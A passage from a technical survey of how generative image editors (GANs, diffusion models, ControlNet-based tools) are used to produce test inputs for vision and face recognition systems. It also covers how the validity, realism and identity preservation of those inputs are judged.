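The people in their dataset are all synthetic. To edit a real seed, a tester must first find a w that reproduces it. *SCHIGAND* (Kadali, Jehan-Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more closely w captures a photograph's fine details, the worse it tends to respond to edits. HyperStyle, a tool in the paper's pipeline, reduces this problem by slightly adjusting the generator's parameters for each photograph. Some of the difference between seed and mutant may therefore arise before the tester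 makes any edit.

### Diffusion models steered by text and outlines

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs in many small steps and teaching the network to reverse them. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. A text prompt can steer each step.

Text prompts give the tester the widest choice of conditions, such as snow, a sunset or a particular style of sunglasses, but little control over where objects appear. The prompt "a car on a snowy street" produces an image whose layout need not match the seed image, so the tester can't rely on the seed's labels if the system under test must label each pixel as road, vehicle or pedestrian.

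Matching a text description more closely can also make the images less realistic. Kadali and colleagues generated faces by adjusting StyleGAN's latent vector step by step to match descriptions of age, ethnic background and sex. They stopped at 20 steps because more steps improved the match but made the faces less realistic. The tool also rendered hair texture poorly for some demographic groups, which they attribute to biased training data.

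ControlNet adds control over the layout. It attaches a trainable side network to a diffusion model whose own parameters stay frozen. The side network receives a control signal c, such as a drawing of the outlines in a photograph, and adds a correction to each layer:

h_j = F_j(h_{j−1}) + γ · G_j(h_{j−1} + c)

F_j is a frozen layer of the diffusion model, G_j is the corresponding layer of the side network, and h_j is the output passed to the next layer. The factor γ sets the strength of the control. It starts at zero, so the side network has no effect until training adjusts γ. The training data must pair each photograph with a prompt and a control signal.

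DILLEMA, a tool by Baresi and colleagues, combines ControlNet with a language model. A captioning model first describes the seed, for example as "a gray car driving down a foggy street". The language model takes this caption and a description of the task, identifies what could change without affecting the right answer, and suggests alternatives. It then writes a new caption, such as "a red car driving down a snowy street", and ControlNet generates the new image from this caption and the seed's outlines.

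The language model rewrites the whole caption because swapping single words can produce nonsense. In the caption "a road in a tundra covered in snow during a snowy day", replacing "tundra" with "desert" would leave a desert covered in snow. The method needs no training for new conditions. Producing and using 125,000 test images took Baresi and colleagues 96 hours on one graphics processor, or about three seconds per image.

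The tester has to rely on the language model to identify what is safe to change. One published example turns a yellow bird blue and treats "bird" as the label. But ImageNet, the dataset used in that experiment, has separate classes for goldfinches and indigo buntings, so changing a bird's colour can change the correct label. The language model may also keep suggesting the same alternatives, such as red cars, which skews the test set. The image generator receives only the caption and the outlines, so other details can be lost. In some driving scenes the pedestrians disappeared, and a face redrawn from its outlines would probably look like a different person.

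For faces, testers can use DreamBooth, which trains the diffusion model further on three to five pictures of one person so that prompts can place that person in new poses and surroundings. Kadali and colleagues use it as the last stage of their pipeline.

### Generators that use the system's own output

None of these methods takes the system under test into account. A tester can also use the system's output to guide the generator towards images that the system gets wrong. Three recent tools do this in different ways.

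**Mimicry.** Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, look for pictures on the border between two classes. Mimicry generates a picture with a version of StyleGAN that can draw a chosen class, and the system classifies it. Suppose the most likely class is "car" and the next is "truck". The tool then generates a truck and mixes the two latent lists, w₀ for the car and w_g for the truck:

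w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_g

StyleGAN uses a separate copy of w at each layer of the network, so κ can differ between layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Using the truck's w only in the last layers mainly recolours the car, while using it in the first three changes the car's shape.

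A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, searches for values of κ that make the two confidence scores p and q nearly equal by minimising |p − q| / (p + q). Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give 0.33, and scores of 0.45 and 0.43 give 0.02. Nearly equal scores are not necessarily a mistake by the classifier, since the tool may have drawn something between a car and a truck.

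**GIFTbench.** Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a common search for several kinds of generator, and later work calls the diffusion version GIFTbench. It changes the latent list z by adding random noise ε, scaled by a step size δ:

z′ = z + δ·ε

The search keeps the candidates with the lowest fitness, which is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative fitness means the model misclassifies the image. For example, if the expected class scores 0.40 and the highest other class scores 0.45, the fitness is −0.05. The algorithm recombines the best candidates and changes them again. If a round brings no improvement, it doubles δ.

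With a GAN that draws handwritten digits, the search found a misclassification for 8% of the starting pictures at one starting value of δ and for 97% at a value ten times larger. Larger steps also make the picture more likely to stop showing the right digit. Of the three kinds of generator that Maryam and colleagues compared, only the variational autoencoder starts from real test images, which its encoder turns into latent lists. The GANs and diffusion models start from random lists.

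**HyNeA.** Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, replace the random search with gradients. HyNeA borrows ControlNet's design of a frozen diffusion model and a trainable side network, but it does not need a dataset of photographs and control signals. It trains the side network afresh for each test image:

1. The diffusion model draws a picture X₀ from random noise, and the system under test classifies it.
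2. HyNeA copies parts of the diffusion model to form the side network, which has no effect at first. The system's prediction serves as the control signal.
3. The two networks together draw a new picture X, and the system classifies that too.
4. HyNeA computes a loss from the new prediction and the change in the picture. It traces the loss back through all the denoising steps and adjusts only the side network.
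5. The process repeats until the system's prediction changes.

For a classifier, the loss is

L = ‖X − X₀‖ + CE(P(X), t)

The first term measures how much the pixel values differ from those of the original picture, X₀. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the system P gives a low score to t, the wrong class the tester wants it to output. Minimising the sum therefore produces a picture close to X₀ that the system misclassifies as t.

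HyNeA uses a generated image as its reference X₀ instead of a photograph. For ImageNet, the generator draws a given class, and HyNeA checks that the system recognises it. For faces, the generator draws a random face, and HyNeA takes the system's own prediction of each attribute as the starting point. If the classifier misses the glasses on that face and HyNeA then makes it detect them, HyNeA counts a success even though the new prediction is correct. HyNeA might also flip the prediction by removing glasses from the image, because the pixel term limits the size of a change but not its meaning.

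Weissl, Riccio and their co-authors compared the three tools on ImageNet classes and CelebA faces. Structural similarity measures how closely the final picture matches its starting picture, and identical pictures score 1.

| Task | Tool | Predictions changed | Runs of the system per image | Seconds per image | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 94 | 0.76 |
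| ImageNet | Mimicry | 82% | 2,498 | 109 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | GIFTbench | 100% | 700 | 206 | 0.56 |
| Face attributes | HyNeA | 100% | 30 | 221 | 0.90 |
| Face attributes | Mimicry | 1% | 2,673 | 52 | 0.49 |
| Face attributes | GIFTbench | 47% | 1,796 | 1,217 | 0.76 |

The ImageNet figures are for one of three classifiers, WideResNet-50. HyNeA needed far fewer runs of the system because it uses gradients to choose how to change the picture. Each run took longer because the gradients have to be calculated back through the whole diffusion process. Mimicry almost never changed a face attribute because each attribute is either present or absent, which leaves no second most likely class to aim for. The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers replaced Mimicry's own objective with HyNeA's, and GIFTbench supported only two of the ten ImageNet classes.

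HyNeA also requires access to the internals of the system under test, because the gradient has to pass through them. It could not test an online face recognition service that returns only a score. Mimicry and GIFTbench need only the system's outputs, but their thousands of runs per image would be expensive on a service that charges for each comparison.

Edit strength remains a problem in HyNeA, where it depends on the learning rate, which sets how much the side network changes at each step. At very low rates, a single ImageNet picture took up to 20 minutes to make. High rates cut this to less than 200 seconds for most pictures, but those pictures looked visibly worse.

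### Choosing which mutants to make

A small set of edits can produce more mutants than anyone can check. Zhu and colleagues applied each of AttGAN's 13 edits to 200 seeds, which gave 13 × 200 = 2,600 mutants. There are 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 unordered pairs of edits, so testing every pair would add 78 × 200 = 15,600 mutants. Seven pairs make no sense, because three combine two hair colours and four combine baldness with a hair colour or a fringe. Leaving these out reduces the additional mutants to 71 × 200 = 14,200.

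Zhu and colleagues describe several strategies for choosing among the possible mutants. An exhaustive strategy applies every edit with every setting to every seed, then to the resulting mutants, until no new mutants appear. If each of the 13 edits is either applied or not and the order does not matter, this gives 2¹³ = 8,192 versions of each seed, or about 1.6 million images across all seeds. If an edit has a continuous setting, such as an angle, the process may never end.

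A combinatorial strategy covers only small groups of edits. Zhu and colleagues call a test set 2-way complete if, for every seed and every ordered pair of edits, some mutant of that seed has had both edits in that order. There are 156 ordered pairs, but they note that face edits often give the same result in either order. AttGAN can also make several edits in one step. When separate tools make the edits, the order can matter. For example, blurring a face after adding glasses blurs the frame, but adding glasses to a blurred face leaves the frame sharp.

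Their definition also lets one mutant cover many ordered pairs of edits. Two mutants per seed would be enough, because a face given all 13 edits covers 78 ordered pairs and a second face given them in reverse order covers the rest. But contradictory edits, such as baldness and a blond fringe, do not make a useful test, and a tester could not tell which edit caused a violation. Limiting each mutant to two edits avoids these problems but requires a separate mutant for each ordered pair.

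A random strategy picks a seed and an edit by chance until the budget runs out. It is easy to carry out, and the share of violations estimates the violation rate for that mixture of seeds and edits, but it may miss a small group of seeds by chance. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, divide the possible tests into groups and select from each in proportion to its size. If a collection has 600 young, 300 middle-aged and 100 old faces, a sample of 50 would contain 30, 15 and 5. They proved that this is never worse than random selection at detecting faults, however the tester forms the groups. Their experiments used eight ordinary programs and no vision models. Five old faces would be too few for comparing error rates between age groups, so a tester would do better to take equal numbers from each group.

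A search strategy, such as the one in GIFTbench, uses a fitness function to choose which mutants to alter next. For face recognition, the fitness could be the similarity score between the seed and the mutant, and the search would favour edits that lower it.

Bisection looks for a point at which the output changes. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a program that sorts numbers into two classes. If a and b fall into different classes, the tester tries the midpoint (a + b)/2, keeps the half in which the class changes, and repeats. Averaging the pixels of two photographs would produce a double exposure, so for images, bisecting the strength of an edit makes more sense. Suppose a system accepts a face with an edit at strength 0 and rejects it at strength 1. If it accepts the face at 0.5 but rejects it at 0.75 and 0.625, the change lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Four more tests would narrow this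 to a range of less than 0.01. However, the method finds only one such point, and the system may also reject the face at a lower strength that the tester never tried.

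## Validity, realism and label preservation

A generator can produce thousands of mutants, and the system under test will return an answer for every one. Ordinary programs often check their input first. A square-root function, for example, can reject a negative number. But a network that classifies animals accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so it will name an animal even for a photograph of a car. The tester therefore has to check what a mutant shows before treating a violation as a mistake by the system.

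### Three separate properties

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. Realism, a separate property, is how much the image looks like a real photograph. Label preservation means the mutant shows the same class as its seed.

| Seed and mutant | Valid | Realistic | Label preserved |
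|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a dog becomes a cartoon dog | yes | no | yes |
| A handwritten 5 becomes a perfect 1 | yes | yes | no |
| A photograph of a dog becomes a photograph of a car (animal classifier) | no | yes | no |
| A handwritten 5 becomes a smudge | no | no | no |

A classifier that predicts "1" for the perfect 1 is correct even though it violates the metamorphic relation, as with the 6 rotated into a 9. A violation can be a true failure only if the mutant is valid and has kept its label.

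Researchers disagree about realism. Weissl and colleagues' paper on HyNeA says that a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if people can tell what it shows. That contradicts Riccio and Tonella's definition, although Riccio co-wrote both papers. The answer probably depends on where the system will be used. An app that sorts pictures from the internet will receive cartoon dogs, but a car's camera will rarely record one. It seems clearer to ask first whether the mutant has a right answer, and then, as a separate question, whether the system is ever likely to receive such a picture.

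### People's judgements of five generators

Riccio and Tonella ran the first large comparison of generators on these properties. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST, small colour photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and ImageNet. Two of the five generators alter pixels. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of the picture, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. This method does not work for complex photographs.

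Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, all of which the system misclassified. The expected label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people online and had two of them look at each image. For a digit image, each person chose one of the ten classes or answered that it showed no digit. The researchers left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "kept" is the percentage of valid images that still showed the expected class.

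| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

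Test images can be valid and still lose their original label, as most of Sinvad's house-number images did. The two assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and recognised a digit in 67 of those 74 (90%). Only about six of the 67 were still a 5. The classifier may well have given the correct answer on most of the others.

Sinvad's search method makes this outcome likely. It keeps changing a picture until the classifier no longer labels it "5". These changes can expose a weakness in the classifier, but they can also produce a different digit, since a network trained on house numbers generates all ten digits well. DLFuzz's noise is too faint to turn a handwritten 5 into something else, but its images stay so close to the seeds that they add little to the original test set.

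DLFuzz's result on house numbers is harder to explain, because noise that people can barely see should not change half of the labels. These photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might misread many of them even without any edits. Ratings of the unaltered house numbers would have settled the question, but Riccio and Tonella report none. Some of the loss attributed to the generators in the table may therefore come from the seeds.

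The causes of the invalid images were more obvious. DeepXplore's lighting edit made some digits almost completely white or black. DeepJanus turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines. Sinvad's worst ImageNet pictures were patchworks of unrelated parts. Feature Perturbations uses the same kind of generative network for ImageNet, but keeps the network's internal values within the range seen in training. People accepted all 20 of its pictures as valid.

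### Automated validators

Paying two people to look at every mutant is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, both built on a variational autoencoder. This network has an encoder and a decoder, like AttGAN's generator, but it only has to reproduce the image it receives. The tester trains it on the same images as the system under test, so it reproduces similar images accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. The validator measures the difference between an image and its reproduction, called the reconstruction error, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold.

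SelfOracle sets the threshold from the training images alone. It fits a gamma distribution to their reconstruction errors, and the tester chooses what share of those images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

DAIV also needs a set of anomalies, pictures that certainly do not belong to the task. For handwritten digits, these were pictures of clothing. DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel, and DAIV uses them to compute a fidelity score that is high for familiar pictures. It then tries many thresholds for this score and keeps the one that best separates the training images from the anomalies.

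Averaged over the three collections, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so by their own counts, a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people on an average of about 88% (about 96% of the handwritten digits, 81% of the house numbers and 87% of the ImageNet pictures).

A more useful test is how many of the 95 images that people rejected were also rejected by each validator. SelfOracle rejected 29 and DAIV rejected 40. SelfOracle's 29 were all house numbers generated by DeepJanus, but it also rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's house numbers that people could read. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, SelfOracle was wrong more often than right, accepting all 18 that people rejected and rejecting 60 of the 75 that people recognised. Every MNIST image has a black background, so a slightly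 grey background differs from the autoencoder's training images even when the digit is legible.

Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture, including the six that people rejected. ImageNet is so varied that the autoencoder learns to redraw almost any texture or edge, including the ordinary ones that make up a meaningless patchwork. DAIV had the additional problem that its anomalies were celebrity faces, which share many of these features, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

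Neither method checks label preservation. A perfect 1 made from a 5 resembles the training images as much as any other 1 does, so its reconstruction error is low.

### Ratings of newer generators

Maryam and colleagues therefore used only people, 364 of them, to judge images from their three kinds of generator, again with two people per image. The table gives the results for the larger of two starting step sizes. The first number in each cell is how many of the images that the classifier got wrong were valid and had kept their label, and the second is the total that it got wrong.

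| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did best on most of the photographs and worst on the digits. It was trained on colour pictures, and the researchers suspect that small digits give it too little detail. Even on photographs, realistic images often no longer matched their label. In the teddy bear task, people judged 82 of the 87 diffusion images valid but saw a teddy bear in only 46.

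Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger starting step made images less valid or less likely to keep their label. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their search doubles the step whenever it stops making progress, so a run that starts with small steps may end with large ones.

Their percentages are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because the two studies treat disagreement differently. Suppose two people look at 100 images. They both recognise 60, both reject 15 and disagree about 25. Riccio and Tonella leave out the disagreements, so they would count 60 of 75, or 80%, as valid. Maryam and colleagues divide by all 100 images, which gives 60%. By their method, 67% of Sinvad's house-number images would be valid instead of 90%. The lower figure arguably fits the definition better, since people can't confidently label an image that only one of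 two recognises.

Weissl and colleagues asked people whether images produced by three tools for ImageNet classes still showed the intended class, and how realistic they looked. HyNeA scored 0.787 for label preservation, GIFTbench 0.463 and Mimicry 0.287. Their realism scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.750, 0.438 and 0.388. The order is plausible, because HyNeA makes smaller changes, but the study was small, with 20 usable responses, and each person saw only one of two batches of images. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.336.

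The comparison with GIFTbench is especially uncertain because it used only four GIFTbench images, two of pizza and two of teddy bears. In Maryam and colleagues' study, 109 of 160 diffusion images of these two classes (68%) kept their label.

Weissl and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute for the realism ratings. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. When they varied HyNeA's learning rate, ranking the settings by FID gave much the same order as people's ratings (rank correlation 0.82). FID could help a tester choose a generator's settings, but it scores a whole set of images, so it cannot identify the bad ones.

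**Truncation.** Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a simple way to make a GAN's images more recognisable. Before drawing a picture, the program moves its latent list w towards the average list w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 the list moves halfway to the average. The researchers collected 25 misclassified images for each setting and asked two assessors whether each was a valid example of its source class, which tests validity and label preservation together. For handwritten digits, they accepted 11 images without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. For CIFAR-10, they accepted 13, 17 and 16. Clothing was already easy to recognise without truncation, and they accepted 23 of 25 images.

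Moderate truncation probably helps with digits, but a difference of three images does not show that 0.6 is better than 0.5. Truncation also made the accepted digits more alike. The assessors settled their disagreements by discussion, which adds a third way of counting. The researchers acknowledge that labels from two people are subjective.

To check whether images edited by DILLEMA kept their labels, Baresi and colleagues had five raters judge each image and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. In a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet images, 299 had kept their label. Among 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong, the share fell to 82.7%. Some drop is expected, because a classifier is more likely to "fail" on an image that no longer shows the labelled object.

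However, the two figures are inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53.3% of all the edited pictures. If 17.3% of those had lost their label, they alone would make up about 9% of the whole set, or roughly 28 pictures in a random sample of 300, but the raters found one. The researchers used two types of question, so the wording may explain part of the gap. The lower figure is the safer guide to how many of the apparent failures were genuine.

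For driving scenes, raters confirmed that the edit had preserved the road in 98.9% of the pictures on which they agreed and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13 pictures.

### Asking a person only about the uncertain cases

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined automated and human checks. They worked with SmartInside AI, a Korean company whose software detects defects in photographs of power lines. To prepare for Canadian weather, the company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs at three strengths each. Some of the resulting images were useless, including one in which a white-out hid the equipment completely.

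Their validator, HiL-TV, compares each mutant with its seed using 13 measures. Some compare pixels, and others compare the features that a trained network extracts from the two pictures. A simple classifier learns from an initial set of labelled pairs which combinations of values indicate a valid edit. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The classifier judges every remaining pair and states its confidence.
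2. HiL-TV accepts the judgements whose confidence reaches a set threshold.
3. A person labels a small random batch of the pairs left over.
4. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and the process repeats until no pairs remain.

On the power-line pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On a public set of small photographs of cars and other objects, the same accuracies required people to label 48.8% and 82.1% of the pairs, so the method saved little work at 99% accuracy.

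These accuracies count every pair assigned to a person as correct, because the researchers used the stored labels in place of a person's answers. A real person would make some mistakes. When overall accuracy was 96%, the automatic judgements alone were right about 95% of the time on the power-line pictures and 92% on the public set.

Still, HiL-TV clearly beat the older methods with the same number of human labels. One reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the validity labels (0.02 on the power-line pictures and −0.09 on the public set). The researchers think an autoencoder designed for each collection might do better, but many companies would not have the expertise to build one.

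The power-line pictures also show that judging label preservation can require expert knowledge. After three hours of training, two labellers could identify distorted or illogical pictures but could not tell whether a cracked insulator in the seed was still cracked in the mutant, so the company's experts had to review every picture the labellers had passed.

### Vision-language models as validators

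A vision-language model can answer the question that an autoencoder cannot, namely what the picture shows. Several studies from 2026 compare such models with people as judges of generated images:

| Study | What the model judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *GenOlympiad* (2026) | whether images passed or failed 365 checks | 95.3% agreement with people |
| *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) | whether 100 images showed the intended target | 98% agreement |
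| *MDMR-Bench* (2026) | 5,924 yes-or-no questions about images based on several reference pictures | about 85% agreement for three commercial models, 80% for an open one |
| *ImagenWorld* (2026) | ratings of relevance to the prompt, visual defects and other qualities | close to human agreement on relevance, too lenient on defects |

The models do well at identifying whether a picture shows a certain object, and less well on details. The way the tester asks also affects their answers. In *GenOlympiad*, 117 questions depended on particular evidence in the image. The model's answers matched people's on 68.4% of these when it was asked directly, and on 91.5% when an added step tied the answer to that evidence.

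Realism is harder to judge. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used several models to judge the realism of artificial weather. Gemini accepted 99.4% of real photographs but only 43.8% of edited ones, the lowest share of any judge. Agreement between judges ranged from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.69. Without human ratings, the study could not determine whether Gemini detected defects that the others missed or was too strict. The researchers recommend using the scores only to rank editing methods.

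Most of this evidence comes from images generated from prompts. A search instead selects mutants that confuse a neural network, so the judge is more likely to share the system's mistakes on them. In the closest test, Duan and colleagues had a judge model examine edits that had already changed another model's answer, and it mostly agreed with people about the failures it confirmed. A tester could reasonably let such a model sort the mutants first, provided that people check samples of both the accepted and the rejected mutants.

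### Human performance as the standard

All these methods judge mutants after the generator has made them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead measure beforehand how much change people can tolerate. Their principle is that an image change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either.

To apply it, they needed a common scale for different edits. The setting of the editing program is a poor measure, because the same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an established estimate of how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered picture. The visual change between a picture x and its altered version x′ is

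Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

If the change is invisible or improves the picture, Δ is 0. In the paper's examples, Δ was 0.507 for a change in brightness and 0.985 for a strong blur.

About 2,000 participants then judged whether original and altered photographs showed a car. The edits were frost, blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes to brightness, contrast and colour. From the answers, the researchers estimated the largest Δ that did not affect people's performance, which they write as t. For frost, people remained as accurate as before up to 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. The first limit leads to this requirement:

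accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ t ≥ accuracy on the original images

A tester can check this automatically by generating images within the limit. Hu and colleagues did so for 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that tests with nearly invisible changes had missed. The requirement concerns averages, so it does not guarantee that every picture within the limit is recognisable. It also compares a system's accuracy on changed pictures with its own accuracy on the originals, so a classifier that is right on 60% of the original pictures and 60% of the frosty ones satisfies it.

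VIF works for edits that resemble blurring, fading or added noise. It cannot be used to set a limit for edits that add glasses or redraw a face, because it measures lost visual information, not what the picture shows. Even for simpler edits, a limit set on one image collection may not suit another. In Ghobari and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between VIF and validity was 0.70 on the power-line pictures and 0.15 on the public set, which came from Hu and colleagues' own experiments with people.

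A human standard is easiest to justify when the system replaces a person. If a human driver would recognise a car through frost, passengers can fairly expect an automated car to do the same. The label is also usually a human judgement, since only people decide whether an untidy digit is a 5.

But the measured limit depends on the task and the time participants were given. Ghobari and colleagues report that participants who labelled the public set had at most 200 milliseconds per image. With more time, they would probably have labelled more heavily altered images correctly. They also had to distinguish only cars from everything else. Frost that leaves a car recognisable may hide the details that distinguish two models of car, so a system with finer classes needs its own experiment. An experiment on cracked insulators would need expert participants.

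Human vision is also a poor upper limit on what a system should be expected to recognise. Suppose an edit darkens a photograph of a cat until its pixel values lie between 2 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On an ordinary screen the picture looks black, so nobody can label it and it is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition. But a program can still amplify the differences between the pixels, and the tester knows from the seed image that the correct label is "cat". Discarding this test makes sense for a phone's photo album, but a buyer of a night-time security camera expects it to detect what a guard cannot see, and would want to know that it failed.

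## Whether an edited face is still the same person

Changing a dog's coat from brown to black doesn't change its label, "dog." In face recognition, the label is a particular person, so an edit can make the label wrong even if the image is still a valid, realistic picture of a face. If the system rejects the original and edited images as a pair, the tester has to know that the edit preserved the person's identity before counting the rejection as a false non-match.

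### Why identity is easier to lose than a class

Dogs and cars look so different that only a large editing error could turn one into the other. Faces all have the same parts in the same arrangement, and two people of similar age and colouring may differ by only a few millimetres in the width of the jaw or the distance between the eyes. An editor that redraws the whole face can easily move a feature that far, and someone who sees only the mutant cannot notice the change.

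Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, edited photographs of 120 people, changing 3 to 15 attributes each time, and asked 78 participants which of two edited versions looked more like the original. The proportions of the face and the height of the forehead influenced the answers more than the size of the mouth or the colour of the lips. If an edit meant only to add lipstick also lengthens the face slightly, the lengthening may reduce the resemblance more than the lipstick does.

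An edited image can look realistic and still appear to show a different person. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) describes this problem with images of the retina, which, like faces, differ from person to person. The researchers chose the settings of three editing methods for realism and for success at the requested edit. With one method, people comparing the original and edited images judged them to show different eyes more often than the same eye. A weaker edit preserved identity better with little loss of realism.

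Identity labels also differ from class labels in what makes them correct. An untidy digit is a 5 if people read it as a 5, but a photograph is of Ana if she was in front of the camera, however poor the likeness. Identical twins are two people even though they look alike. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers on 11 sets of synthetic faces, and only one set produced a recogniser that told twins apart better than chance. They attribute this to how such sets define identity, with sufficiently similar faces treated as one person.

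No camera recorded the edited face, so the tester has to ask whether Ana could look like this if she had made the change that the edit represents.

### Which edits a correct system must see through

Hair colour is the easiest case. People dye their hair, and a correct system must still match them, as long as the edit changed only the hair.

A system should still match someone who has put on ordinary glasses, unless its rules require a bare face. Dark sunglasses hide the eyes, so a system that gives no answer may be behaving correctly. Removing glasses from an image is harder than adding them, because the editor has to invent what the frame hid.

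Adding a beard to a face image makes a more reliable test than removing one. A man may grow a beard after his passport photograph is taken, and the system should still match him, although less of his face is visible. When a beard is removed, the generator has to fill in a chin that the seed image never showed. The new chin may be plausible but not his, so a system that rejects the match could be right. Zhu and colleagues' AttGAN operators both add and remove beards, so a tester who uses them should count additions and removals separately and give more weight to the additions.

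Whether a face recognition system should still match a face after an edit to its **apparent age** depends on how many years the edit adds or removes. A passport gate that accepts passports issued ten years ago must match adults across ten years, but nobody expects it to match a man with his photograph as a toddler. AttGAN's age attribute is not measured in years. People also age differently, so a face has no single correct older version. A rejection is reasonable evidence of a weakness after a slight ageing edit, but not after a drastic one.

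AttGAN's "Male" operator makes a man look like a woman or a woman look like a man. It can alter the jaw, brow and skin together, and the result may look more like a sibling than the same person. A correct system could either match or reject such a pair, so the edit supports no pass-or-fail relation. A passport gate should recognise people who change their gender presentation, but testing this requires real photographs. AttGAN learned how the men and women in its training photographs differ, which is a poor guide to how one person's face changes.

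### Certifying identity with a recogniser

The cheapest check uses another face recognition network. If f(x) is the network's vector for the seed and f(x′) its vector for the mutant, the developers of a generator can add an identity loss to its training:

L_id = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. A tester can also apply the network afterwards and keep only mutants whose similarity to the seed meets a set threshold.

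Such scores do distinguish editors that preserve a face well from those that don't. *FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that removes injuries from photographs of the dead so that relatives can identify them. It also compares six editors on ordinary changes to hair colour, beards, glasses and expression, using the recogniser AuraFace. Average similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.77, with FlowID scoring highest. Its score fell to 0.61 without the mask that confines an edit to the relevant part of the picture.

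An average similarity score can hide a minority of faces that were changed into someone else. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) therefore also calculate the share of images that reach a similarity threshold, for a range of thresholds. They work for Phota Labs, which makes one of the tools they compared.

This check becomes circular when the system under test is also a face recogniser. Let R be the recogniser used to certify the mutants and S the system under test.

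1. A mutant is a fair test only if it still shows the person in the seed.
2. The tester therefore discards every mutant whose similarity to its seed, as measured by R, is below a limit.
3. R sometimes gives low scores to two pictures of the same person, so the tester also discards some mutants that preserved identity but that R finds hard.
4. S tends to find the same mutants hard.
5. The discarded mutants therefore include a disproportionate share of S's failures, and S looks better than it is.

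The first two steps describe the procedure, and the third holds for any recogniser that ever rejects a mated pair (two images of the same person). The size of the distortion depends on the fourth. Suppose 900 mutants preserve identity, and S and R each wrongly reject 90 of them, so the true failure rate of S is 10%. Discarding R's 90 rejections leaves 810 mutants.

| Mutants that both S and R reject | Failures of S that remain | Measured failure rate |
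|---|---|---|
| 9 (overlap by chance) | 81 of 810 | 10% |
| 60 | 30 of 810 | 3.7% |
| 90 (identical errors) | 0 of 810 | 0% |

If the system under test, S, and the network that checks identity, R, are the same network with the same threshold, S cannot fail. R can also approve an edited face that no longer shows the same person. A system that correctly rejects this face is then wrongly marked as failing, while a system similar to R probably accepts it and passes. Both effects favour systems similar to R. An identity loss can have a similar effect earlier, while the generator is being trained, because it trains the generator to avoid changes that R penalises.

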